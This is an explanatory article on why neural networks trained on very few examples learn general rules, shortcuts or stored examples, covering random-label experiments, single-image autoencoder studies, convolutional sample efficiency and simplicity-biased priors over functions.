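# Simplicity bias and memorisation in neural networks trained on very small datasets

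## What does it mean to learn a rule rather than store examples?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output, such as the word "dog". The output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from examples, which are inputs paired with the correct outputs, or labels. A large network can reproduce the labels of a small set of examples in many ways. It might learn a general rule that also works on new inputs, store the examples, or use a shortcut that happens to work on them. Research on simplicity bias and memorisation studies what determines which of these happens. The question is easiest to see with very small datasets, because a few examples rule out few of the possible solutions.

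### How a network trains

Most networks calculate in layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. A network's width is the number of units in each layer, and its depth is the number of layers.

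Training starts from random weights, usually small ones. Gradient descent computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that would lower the loss. It repeats this thousands of times or more. The usual variant, stochastic gradient descent, uses a small random batch of examples at each step. Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so keeps down the weight norm, the overall size of the weights.

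To judge a trained network, researchers divide their data into training data, used to set the weights, and test data, held out to measure how the network does on new inputs. A network that makes no errors on its training data has a perfect fit, even if it makes errors on other inputs. Modern networks reach a perfect fit easily because they are overparameterised, meaning they have far more weights than the fit requires.

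A network has learned a rule if it fits the training examples and also gives the intended answer on other inputs. It has memorised the examples if fitting them gives it no correct information about other inputs.

### A puzzle with four examples

Suppose a learner sees the answers for four of the eight possible three-bit inputs: 000 gives 0, 011 gives 0, 101 gives 1 and 110 gives 1. Both "copy the first bit" and "output 1 if the last two bits differ and 0 otherwise" fit all four.

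| Input | Answer shown | Copy the first bit | Do the last two bits differ? | Stored list, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 001 | none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | none | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two candidates disagree on every unseen input, and which one is the rule depends on what the puzzle's maker intended. A lookup table that stores the four answers and returns 0 for anything else gets two of the four unseen inputs right whichever candidate was intended, which is no better than chance. A learner that settles on the unintended candidate gets all four wrong.

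Many more candidates than these fit the four examples. Each of the four unseen inputs can have the answer 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to complete the table. Any guess about the four blanks matches one of these completions entirely, gets three answers right in four of them, two in six, one in four and none in one, so on average it gets two out of four right. The same holds for longer inputs. *A measure for the complexity of Boolean functions* reports that the average error over all functions that fit the examples is one half, whatever the learning algorithm.

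Something other than the data must therefore lead a learner to one perfect fit instead of another. This is called inductive bias. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, take the "no-free-lunch" theorems to show that a learning algorithm must have an inductive bias of some kind.

Real networks have a marked preference for simpler functions. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) used a larger version of the same puzzle, with 15-bit inputs in which only three bits mattered. The training data contained every input in which those three bits included an even number of 1s, as in the four examples above. Each label was a weighted sum of three terms, each comparing a different pair of the three bits. On the training inputs, comparing two of the bits always gives the same result as the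 third bit alone. After training, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) computed something very close to a weighted sum of single bits. That simpler function fits all 16,384 training inputs, but on the other 16,384 it gives answers of the right size and the wrong sign.

### A network that is a list

A network can also behave exactly like the stored list. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For the puzzle, n is 4 and d is 3, so 11 weights are enough.

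1. Turn each input into a single number z, by counting 4 for the first bit, 2 for the second and 1 for the third. The four examples land at 0, 3, 5 and 6. This takes three weights.
2. Give each example a unit that switches on just before it, here at −1, 1.5, 4 and 5.5. This takes four weights.
3. Working from left to right, choose the strength of each unit so that its example comes out right. This takes the last four.

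The units at −1 and 1.5 get strength 0, because the total is already correct without them. The unit at 4 gets strength 1 and the unit at 5.5 gets strength −2. The finished network computes max(z − 4, 0) − 2 × max(z − 5.5, 0), which gives the correct outputs of 0, 0, 1 and 1 on the four examples. The unseen inputs have z values of 1, 2, 4 and 7, and the network returns 0 for all of them.

Copying the first bit takes one hidden unit. The other candidate, which computes max(b − c, 0) + max(c − b, 0) from the last two bits, b and c, takes two. An ordinary network with four hidden units can represent any of the three fits, and only the weights differ.

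### The random-label experiment

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that gradient descent finds them. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it does on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all small colour photographs in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a random one, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane", and trained standard image networks on this data without changing the training settings. Nothing in such data carries over to new pictures, so the best possible test accuracy is that of guessing, about 10%.

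The figures below are percentages correct, for training without weight decay or other explicit aids.

| Network | Weights | Real labels, training | Real labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three plain layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
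| One plain layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Training took longer on random labels than on true ones, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. With only some of the CIFAR10 labels scrambled, the networks still fitted them all, and test error climbed steadily with the share of random labels.

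These results ruled out the explanation that networks generalise because gradient descent, in practice, limits them to a narrow range of functions, however many weights they have. Classical learning theory guarantees good results on new data for a learner limited in this way. But as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, networks with such a limit should have failed to fit the random labels, and these networks fitted them. The small Inception network can store 50,000 arbitrary answers, yet with real labels it still classifies 85.75% of new pictures correctly. Weight decay does not account for this either, since switching it on raised the figure only to 86.03%.

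A network that can memorise everything will therefore not necessarily do so when the data contain something to learn. By 2021, when the same group republished the work as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, random labels had become a common experimental tool. Researchers had shifted their attention to inductive bias, especially simplicity bias, the tendency to learn functions with short descriptions.

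### Telling a rule from its substitutes

The usual test of whether a network has learned a rule is its accuracy on held-out inputs. A network that has only stored its training examples fails this test, as the last column of the table shows, but one that has learned some other substitute for the rule can pass it.

A learner that stores examples can answer a new input by resemblance, giving it the answer of the stored examples most like it. In the puzzle, each unseen input differs by a single bit from three of the four examples. Taking the majority answer of those three gives 0, 0, 1 and 1 for 001, 010, 100 and 111, the same answers as copying the first bit. The majority method and the first-bit rule therefore agree on all eight possible inputs, so no input can distinguish them.

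Removing an example and retraining the network can separate learning a rule from storing examples. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) give each training example a memorisation score, which is the probability that the network labels the example correctly after training on all the data, minus the probability when that example is left out. A score near 1 means the network needed to see the example to label it correctly, while a score near 0 means the rest of the data was enough.

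When we remove any one of the four puzzle examples, a learner that copies whichever bit matches the labels still picks the first bit, so all its scores are 0. For the voting learner, the three remaining examples are all two bits away from the removed one and two of them have the opposite label, so all its scores are 1. The stored list scores 1 on 101 and 110, but 0 on 000 and 011 because its default answer happens to be correct there, so a low score on a single example is weak evidence of a rule.

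The exact test would take millions of training runs to give reasonably precise scores for 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 to 4,000 networks per dataset, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the networks trained on a given example with those that were not. About 32% of ImageNet examples scored 0.3 or more, so networks that generalise well still memorise a good deal. The exact test is practical with a few dozen examples and a small network.

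Removing a single training example is a weak test of whether a model has learned a rule if similar examples stay in the data. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) therefore removed whole neighbourhoods of examples. They trained GPT-2, a small language model by present standards, to add two numbers between 0 and 99. When they picked the test sums at random, the model got all of them right. They then withheld a square block of 441 sums around 50 + 50 and retrained the model on the rest, more than 95% of the total. Accuracy dropped sharply inside the block, whereas a model that had learned to add would not have needed the neighbouring sums.

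In one experiment on film reviews, more varied training data made a network less accurate. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, trained a small network to separate positive reviews from negative ones, using the word "film", which is about equally common in both, as an irrelevant feature. When no training review contained the word, the network correctly classified 84% of test reviews that did. When the word appeared in half the training reviews of one sentiment and none of the other, accuracy on test reviews of the opposite sentiment that contained it fell to 30.1%, although a rule based on sentiment alone would have fitted the new training data just as well. Accuracy was 19.7% when the word and the sentiment coincided completely in training.

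In that last case the word had become a shortcut, a simple feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the intended rule. Held-out data from the same source cannot reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. Under a common definition, which *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) traces to Geirhos and colleagues, a shortcut gives high accuracy on data like the training data but fails when the data change. The useful test inputs are those for which the shortcut and the rule predict different labels.

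LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a shortcut that closely resembles the puzzle. The label depends on whether two particular bits differ (the XOR function), but a third bit agrees with the label in almost all the training data. In a two-layer ReLU network, gradient descent learns the third bit first, exponentially fast, which holds back learning XOR. Even with about as many examples as the network would need to learn XOR alone, accuracy tends to 100% where the third bit agrees with the label and to 0% where it does not. The proof requires the share of examples where the third bit disagrees with the label to shrink towards zero as inputs grow longer. With a fixed share, early evidence suggests that the network eventually learns XOR without losing the shortcut.

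A network may also return the same output whatever the input, which fits the training data perfectly only if all the examples share one answer, as they do when there is just one example. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) count such constant output as memorisation in *Identity Crisis*. They trained networks to return the input image unchanged. After training on 60,000 handwritten digits, three different networks all reproduced new digits well. On pictures that were not digits, only the convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, came reasonably close to copying the input. The other two networks were fully connected, meaning that every unit receives every number from the layer before.

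### When a dataset is very small

Those fully connected networks could not learn the rule "copy the input" from 60,000 examples. But in the three-bit puzzle, one example can be enough. If the only rules a learner can choose are to copy the first, second or third bit, then "011 gives 0" rules out the second and third.

Whether a dataset is "very small" depends on the number of possible inputs and the complexity of the rule. Four examples cover half of all three-bit inputs but only about one in 8,000 of the 32,768 possible 15-bit inputs. If a learner only considers rules that copy a single bit, four well-chosen examples are still enough to identify which of the 15 bits to copy, because four yes-or-no answers can distinguish 16 cases. A learner that treats every function as equally likely needs all 32,768 answers, because each missing answer could still be 0 or 1.

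## What does a network learn from a single example?

In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang and colleagues also trained networks to copy their input using a single picture, a grey handwritten 7 of 28 by 28 pixels. They used gradient descent for two million steps without weight decay, then tested the networks on other digits, blends of digits, pictures of clothing, simple patterns and random dots.

This example is fitted perfectly by both the identity function, which returns whatever picture it receives and is the intended rule, and the constant function, which always returns the 7. Zhang and colleagues made sure that every network they tested could represent the identity. They had expected every network to learn a constant output, but the outcome depended on the architecture.

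| Network | Output for new pictures |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, one layer | Mostly random noise |
| Fully connected, many layers | The training 7 |
| Convolutional, up to 5 layers | The new picture, with some flaws at the edges |
| Convolutional, intermediate depth | Outlines of the new picture |
| Convolutional, 20 layers | The training 7 |

The paper's abstract gives 10 convolutional layers as the limit for copying, but the detailed results show fairly accurate copies only up to five layers. A seven-layer network still copied approximately, and a 14-layer network did not. The same pattern appeared when the single example was the digit 3 or 0, or a colour photograph of a dog or an aeroplane.

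### Why one fully connected layer outputs noise

A single fully connected layer without ReLU multiplies its input by a table of weights, W. For this task the table has 784 rows and 784 columns, or 614,656 weights. The training picture is a column of 784 numbers, x. The loss is half the squared length of Wx − x, and its gradient is (Wx − x)xᵀ, where xᵀ is x written as a row.

Every row of this gradient is a multiple of x, so gradient descent can only add multiples of x to the rows of W. Now take a new input z at right angles to x, which means that multiplying the two pixel by pixel and adding up the results gives zero. The additions to W then have no effect on Wz, and the output for z stays as it was before training. Starting from a random table W₀, training ends at

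W = W₀ + (x − W₀x)xᵀ / |x|²

where |x| is the length of x. Multiplying this table by x gives W₀x + x − W₀x, which is x, so the fit is perfect.

Suppose the training example is a two-pixel picture, (1, 0), and the rows of the starting table are (0.3, −0.5) and (0.2, 0.4). The untrained layer outputs (0.3, 0.2) for this example. With a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent moves the first column of the table from (0.3, 0.2) to (0.37, 0.18). Each further step removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the column approaches (1, 0). The second column stays at (−0.5, 0.4) throughout training.

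| Input | Before training | After training | Identity | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.3, 0.2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.4) | (−0.5, 0.4) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (−0.2, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.4) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

The trained layer copies the part of an input that lies along the example and passes the rest through its random starting weights, so it has learned neither the identity function nor the constant function. *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues, 2018) shows that if the starting weights are all zero, a layer of this kind turns any input into a combination of its training pictures. Small random starting weights give nearly the same result, and large ones obscure it with noise.

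The same algebra helps explain why a fully connected layer could not copy ordinary pictures even after training on 60,000 digits. A layer trained on many examples correctly copies any weighted sum of them, but its response to directions at right angles to all of them stays random. The corners are blank in every handwritten digit, so no training picture varies one corner pixel independently of the others, and more digits would not change the weights that respond to such differences. Pictures of shirts or chequerboards do vary those pixels, so the layer copies them incorrectly.

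### Why a shared filter learns to copy

For a greyscale image, a convolutional layer with a 5 by 5 filter calculates each output pixel from the 5 by 5 patch of input around it, using the same 25 weights at every position. The layer copies its input when the centre weight is 1 and the other 24 are 0.

For example, a filter could be trained on a single strip of five pixels, 0 0 1 0 0, to output the same strip. Its three weights, a, b and c, apply to each pixel's left neighbour, the pixel itself and its right neighbour.

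- At the second pixel, only the right neighbour is lit. The output is c, so c must be 0.
- At the third pixel, the output is b, so b must be 1.
- At the fourth pixel, only the left neighbour is lit. The output is a, so a must be 0.

One strip has determined the whole filter, which now copies any strip. A fully connected layer has 25 weights for the same strip, and the example determines only the five in the lit pixel's column, leaving the other 20 random.

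In the real experiment, a single picture has 784 patches, one around each pixel, and each patch is an example of the same rule, which has only 25 unknown weights. A fully connected layer is trained on the same 784 target values, but it has a separate set of 784 weights for each output pixel, so each set is trained on only one target value.

The patches must differ from one another to be useful. If every pixel of the strip is 1, the only constraint away from the ends is a + b + c = 1, which many blurring filters satisfy. If the filter starts at (0.3, −0.5, 0.2), gradient descent adds a third to each weight and stops at about (0.63, −0.17, 0.53). Given 0 0 1 0 0, this filter outputs 0, 0.53, −0.17, 0.63 and 0, so it has not learned to copy.

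Zhang and colleagues turned this into a theorem for a single convolutional layer. Let m be the number of weights, C the number of colour channels (1 for grey, 3 for colour), and r the patch rank, which is the number of patches in the picture that are not weighted sums of the others. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the average squared error on a new picture is at most

m(m/C − r) / C

For a grey picture and a 5 by 5 filter, the bound is 25 × (25 − r), where r is the rank, or the number of independent patches in the picture. With 25 independent patches the bound is zero, and the layer copies every picture exactly. With 20 it is 125, so the guarantee is weak. In colour, the filter has 225 weights, and the picture needs 75 independent patches for the bound to reach zero. Adding a blank border creates more patches but does not raise the rank or improve the bound.

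The bound also suggests that networks with large filters may not learn to copy their input. A 29 by 29 filter has 841 weights, more than the 784 patches in the picture, so the rank cannot be high enough to guarantee copying. The theorem covers only one layer, but experiments with five layers showed a similar pattern. Outputs became blurrier as the filters grew from 5 by 5 pixels, and networks with 57 by 57 filters, which cover the whole picture from any position, strongly tended to output the same 7 whatever the input.

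A large number of weights did not by itself cause overfitting. Five-layer networks with 1,024 channels, or parallel sets of filters, had about 25 million weights in each middle layer and showed no sign of it. Networks with only three channels often failed to reproduce the centre of the image, although two channels are enough to represent the identity function. Zhang and colleagues suspect unlucky starting weights, which have more influence when there are few channels. Networks trained on the same example also produced visibly different outputs depending on which common method was used to draw the starting weights and which variant of gradient descent was used.

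### How many examples can convolution save?

A wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional one by setting unwanted weights to zero and repeating the filter's weights at each position. A convolutional network can therefore learn from fewer examples only because of which of the possible weights training produces. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved how large the difference in the number of examples needed can be.

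The argument rests on symmetry. A fully connected network trained in the standard way from normally distributed random weights does exactly as well if we rotate all the inputs, so that each pixel becomes a fixed mixture of the old ones. The examples therefore have to supply enough information to determine the rotation, which has d(d − 1)/2 free angles for inputs of d numbers.

In a simple case, each input has 100 pixels, only one of which is lit, and the label is 1 if that pixel is positive and −1 if it is negative. After 49 examples, at least half of new inputs have a lit pixel that was unlit in every example. These inputs are at right angles to all the examples, like (0, 1) in the two-pixel case, so the network's answer on them cannot depend on the correct label, and its overall error is at least a quarter.

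The main theorem uses inputs of 2d random numbers, and the label depends on whether the squares of the first half add up to more than those of the second half. To get the error below a certain fixed level, a fully connected network needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to d², while the number a two-layer convolutional network needs does not grow with d. The result for fully connected networks holds for any width and depth and for many training settings.

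Some popular variants of gradient descent, such as Adam, break the rotation symmetry. But a fully connected network trained with them still does equally well if we shuffle the pixels of every picture in the same way, so it has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Li and colleagues tested this weaker symmetry on a texture task, in which a strip of d pixels has two lit pixels that are either next to each other or have one pixel between them. A fully connected network needs at least d/10 examples to get its average error down to a quarter, which is 79 examples for 784 pixels.

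With probability 1 − δ, a convolutional network that fits its examples can solve the task perfectly after log₂(1/δ) + 2 examples. Nine examples are enough for a 99% chance, regardless of the strip's length. One example of each kind is sufficient because the filter works the same way at every position. The extra examples reduce the chance that all the labels are identical.

Li and colleagues chose tasks that suit convolution, so their results do not predict the size of the gap on ordinary data. The texture theorem assumes that training finds a convolutional network that fits the examples, but does not prove that gradient descent will find one.

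Convolution combines weight sharing with locality, meaning that each unit sees only a small patch. Later work separates the two effects using locally connected networks, which also look at small patches but use different weights for each. *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) compares convolutional, locally connected and fully connected networks on inputs made of k patches of d numbers, with the signal in one patch. The last column applies the paper's formulas to 10 patches of 100 numbers, leaving out constant factors.

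| Network | Local | Shares weights | Examples needed | For k = 10, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Yes | Yes | At most about k + d | 110 |
| Locally connected | Yes | No | At least about kd | 1,000 |
| Fully connected | No | No | At least about k²d | 10,000 |

Weight sharing helps less on real images, because their patches resemble each other. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) analyses networks that see a new random example at each training step. When an input has *k* independent positions, a locally connected network follows the same learning path as a convolutional one but needs exactly *k* times as many examples. When the positions are correlated, the convolutional network's advantage can shrink. If the labels are also noisy and both networks use the same step size, the locally connected network ends with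 the lower error. With step sizes tuned to the length of training, the locally connected network is ahead early on and the convolutional network is ahead later. The 784 patches of one handwritten 7 overlap heavily, so they help training much less than 784 independent examples would.

Image generators can also treat one picture as many examples. A diffusion model generates pictures by learning to remove noise from them. *SinDiffusion* (2022) reports that a model trained on one picture tends to reproduce it exactly when the network's view covers the whole picture. Restricting the view to patches gave varied new pictures in the same style, although a very small view lost the overall structure. *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) instead calculates the best noise removal directly from the picture's patches, without training, which shows that patch statistics alone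 can be enough to produce new pictures from one example. The results are similar to or better than those of earlier single-image diffusion models that needed training.

### Why deeper networks return the 7

The shared filter makes copying easy to learn, yet the 20-layer convolutional network in *Identity Crisis* learned the constant function. Layers with random weights smooth their input, and after about eight of them the shape of the picture is no longer visible. In a seven-layer network, enough of the input reaches the output before training for training to sharpen it into a copy. In a 20-layer network, nothing recognisable reaches the output, and the last layers learn to produce the training image, a 7, whatever the input.

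A convolutional network has difficulty drawing a fixed picture because it applies the same filter at every position. The filter gets no information about where it is except at the edges, where the layer fills in missing neighbours with zeros. The 20-layer network appears to use these edge effects to grow the 7 inwards over its last several layers. On larger or smaller inputs, the drawing changes smoothly and keeps its relation to the corners.

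Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that convolutional networks without ReLU need a minimum depth for a related kind of memory. With 3 by 3 filters, storing an arbitrary picture of s by s pixels takes at least s − 1 layers, however many filters each layer has, because each layer passes information one pixel further and every output pixel must depend on every input pixel. The 5 by 5 filters in *Identity Crisis* pass information two pixels further per layer, so 14 layers connect opposite corners of a 28 by 28 picture. The networks in that paper switched from outlines to the constant 7 at around 15 layers. The match may be a coincidence, since those networks did have ReLU and drew the 7 from the edges. Smaller training pictures also led to the constant at lower depths, which fits this explanation, but Zhang and colleagues point out that smaller pictures also supply fewer examples of the per-pixel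 rule.

The 20-layer convolutional network learned the identity function when trained on 60,000 digits, so it can copy its input. Its failure to do so after training on one example is therefore due at least in part to inductive bias.

Depth had a similar effect in fully connected networks, even without ReLU. A deep stack of such layers tended to return the 7 where a single layer returned noise. The stack can represent the same functions as a single layer, provided no layer is narrower than the input, so the difference must come from how gradient descent changes several layers at once. In a two-layer network, the second layer learns to turn the first layer's pattern for the training example into a 7. A new input produces a different pattern, but the two usually overlap a little, so part of the 7 appears in the output. Consistent with this, when Zhang and colleagues trained only the first layer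 of a two-layer ReLU network, new inputs gave speckled noise, and when they trained both layers, the output moved towards the 7.

Depth mattered more than the number of weights. A network with one hidden layer and 3.2 million weights behaved more like the single-layer network than a network with three hidden layers and 2.5 million weights did.

Adding residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output, strongly biased fully connected networks towards copying their inputs. A residual network with all its weights at zero outputs its input unchanged. The outputs still became noisier as the networks grew deeper.

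Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, studied residual networks without ReLU, trained to copy their input from unlimited noisy examples. In the simplest version, two layers multiply a number by a and then by b, so every pair with ab = 1 computes the identity. Stochastic gradient descent quickly reaches such a pair, then drifts towards a = b = 1 or a = b = −1, where random variation in the gradient is smallest. The average squared gradient is 4(a² + b²), which is 17 for a = 2 and b = ½, and 8 for a = b = 1. Gradient descent can thus favour some weights over others even when they compute the same function.

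### Networks that return stored pictures

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input. When Zhang and colleagues trained autoencoders on two or three digits, the networks that had returned the same 7 for every input instead returned mixtures of the training digits.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a fully connected autoencoder with 14 layers of 128 units on 20 handwritten digits, and it turned arbitrary pictures directly into one of those 20. A U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the picture and then enlarges it again, behaved similarly after training on one colour photograph. It turned white squares, random noise and new photographs into the training photograph. Shrinking the picture lets a convolutional network memorise with far fewer layers, because information travels further across the picture in each layer.

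Other autoencoders reveal their stored pictures only when we repeatedly feed the output back in as input. A training picture is an attractor if inputs close to it move closer each time. For example, a network trained only on the number 5 might compute f(x) = 5 + 0.9(x − 5). Given 5.1, it returns 5.09, which looks like a slightly inaccurate copy of the input. After 50 rounds, the distance from 5 is about half a per cent of what it was.

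In *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019) trained a fully connected autoencoder with 10 layers of 1,024 units on 500 small photographs from ImageNet, and all 500 became attractors. They then applied the network repeatedly to 40,000 test photographs and 20,000 images of random noise, and found no other attractors. The network often restored a training photograph even when half of it was corrupted.

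They also proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained on a single example from suitable starting weights, stores it as an attractor. In their worked case, with two hidden units, each pass through the network shrinks a small deviation from the example to at most 26% of its size, so under 2% is left after three passes. Gradient descent finds weights that make the example an attractor, even though infinitely many other settings of the weights reproduce it without doing so. Jiang and Pehlevan (2020), in *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders*, extended the theory to infinitely wide networks, where one or several examples can become attractors under certain conditions.

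A network that stores examples in this way can still copy new pictures well. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that, for any training set, some two-layer network makes every example an attractor and still reproduces new inputs with an error as small as we like. This network stays close to the identity function everywhere but is slightly flatter at the training examples. The theorem does not show that training will find such a network, but the same paper reports trained autoencoders that have attractors and very low error. *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025) treats memorising and generalising as two ends of a spectrum. Changing the width of an autoencoder's narrowest layer moved the attractors from copies of the training data to more general prototypes that also worked for unseen data.

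### Is a constant picture memorisation?

Always producing the same 7 counts as memorisation only if the intended rule is to copy the input. One example is not enough to show that copying is the rule, because "always draw this 7" fits the example just as well.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues question whether an autoencoder that learns the identity should count as generalising. The identity reproduces every test picture without error, but a network can compute it without learning anything from data. They suggest that an autoencoder could instead count as generalising if it restores damaged versions of its training pictures. An autoencoder with attractors passes this test, while the identity fails because it returns the damage unchanged. The test suits a network meant to serve as a memory, but not the task in *Identity Crisis*, where the aim was to copy pictures the network had never seen.

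The constant function is also simple, in the sense that its output does not depend on the input, so a learner that prefers simple functions might well choose it. By description length, however, the identity is simpler when the training picture is a handwritten 7. A description of the constant function has to include the picture, which takes 6,272 bits at eight bits per pixel, and compression would reduce this without making it negligible. The instruction to copy each pixel is short and stays the same length whatever the picture. For a completely black training picture, the two descriptions would be about equal in length.

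The comparison also depends on the architecture. A fully connected network can output any fixed picture, whatever its input, by setting its last layer's weights to zero and adding a separate fixed number to each output pixel. A convolutional network adds the same number at every position, so to output a fixed 7 it has to build the digit inwards from the edges of the image over several layers, but it can copy its input with a single filter that has one non-zero weight.

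## What makes a function simple, and why do networks favour such functions?

A network is defined by its weights, so any preference for functions with short descriptions must come from the way weights translate into functions. We can study this without training, because a network with random weights already computes some function. If we draw the weights many times, the share of draws that produce a particular function approximates its probability under the prior over functions. A function has a high probability if many different settings of the weights compute it.

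### A prior small enough to work out by hand

Take a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero and 0 otherwise. We draw both weights from a bell curve centred on zero.

| Function | Outputs for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Weights that produce it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0000 | Both negative | 1/4 |
| Is either input 1? | 0111 | Both positive | 1/4 |
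| Copy the first input | 0011 | First positive, second negative and smaller in size | 1/8 |
| Copy the second input | 0101 | Second positive, first negative and smaller in size | 1/8 |
| Is only the first input 1? | 0010 | First positive, second negative and larger in size | 1/8 |
| Is only the second input 1? | 0100 | Second positive, first negative and larger in size | 1/8 |
| Do the inputs differ? | 0110 | None | 0 |
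| Are both inputs 1? | 0001 | None | 0 |

The unit always outputs 0 for 00, which leaves these eight functions. Two of them have a probability of 1/4 and two have a probability of 0, whereas a uniform choice would give each 1/8. Each possible number of 1s in the output (none, one, two or three) is equally likely. In the *Supplementary Information* to a 2025 article in *Nature Communications*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues describe an earlier proof that this pattern holds for any number of inputs. With seven inputs, "always 0" therefore has a probability of 1 in 128, although it is one of 2¹²⁷ functions that output 0 when every input is 0.

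For larger networks, researchers estimate the prior by drawing random weights millions of times and counting the functions that come up.

### Measuring simplicity

To compare probability with simplicity, we need to measure simplicity. The standard theoretical measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string of digits. We can turn a function into a string by listing its outputs in a fixed order. For three-bit inputs from 000 to 111, "copy the first bit" becomes 00001111.

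No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so researchers use substitutes. The most common one in this field is a version of the Lempel-Ziv measure, which is related to methods for compressing computer files. It cuts the string from left to right into pieces, each the shortest stretch that does not occur earlier. The string 00001111 splits into three pieces.

1. The first piece is 0, because nothing comes before it.
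2. The second is 0001. Repeating the first 0 gives 000, but the 1 is new.
3. The third is 111, which repeats the 1.

The measure is the average number of pieces in the string and its reverse, multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. Here that gives 3 × 3 = 9. For a string of identical digits, the measure is just the logarithm, which is 3 at this length.

The table gives this measure and two alternatives for the functions from the four-example puzzle and a few others. Formula length is the number of times inputs appear in the shortest formula made of "and" clauses joined by "or". For example, "the last two bits differ" is "(b and not c) or (c and not b)", which has length four. Sensitivity is the average number of bits that change the answer when we flip them one at a time.

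| Function of three bits | Outputs | Lempel-Ziv | Formula length | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 00000000 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the first bit | 00001111 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy the middle bit | 00110011 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Stored list, otherwise 0 | 00000110 | 10.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Do the last two bits differ? | 01100110 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | 01101001 | 15 | 12 | 3 |

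The three measures give the same simplest and most complex functions but rank those in between differently. The stored list is more complex than comparing the last two bits by formula length, but simpler by the other two measures. Copying the middle bit gets a higher Lempel-Ziv score than copying the first bit only because of the order in which we listed the inputs.

The differences between complexity measures matter less for longer strings. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, compared several measures on functions with seven-bit inputs, whose output strings have 128 digits. The measures all correlated with one another and with the probability of the function, but they did not all capture the same regularities.

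### The bound on probability

Valle Pérez and colleagues started from a result about random computer programs. If we write a program by tossing a coin for each bit, a particular 10-bit program comes up with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, so outputs that have a short program are common. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) had derived a similar rule for other processes that turn inputs into outputs, such as the folding of RNA molecules. Valle Pérez and colleagues applied it to the process that turns weights into functions:

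P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the prior probability of the function f, and K(f) is its approximate complexity. The numbers a and b depend on the network and on the complexity measure, but not on the function. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

One test of simplicity bias used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs, and so 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. In samples of up to 10 billion random draws of the network's parameters, every function that appeared frequently had low Lempel-Ziv complexity.

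The probabilities also followed Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is 1/n times as common as the first. The formula is 1/(88.7 × rank), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions, so it has no adjustable parameters. It gives the most common function about 1.1% of all draws and the thousandth about one in 89,000. If all functions had equal probability, none would be likely to come up even twice. Zipf's law fits the bound because roughly 2^K functions are simpler than one of complexity K, so that function has a rank of about 2^K.

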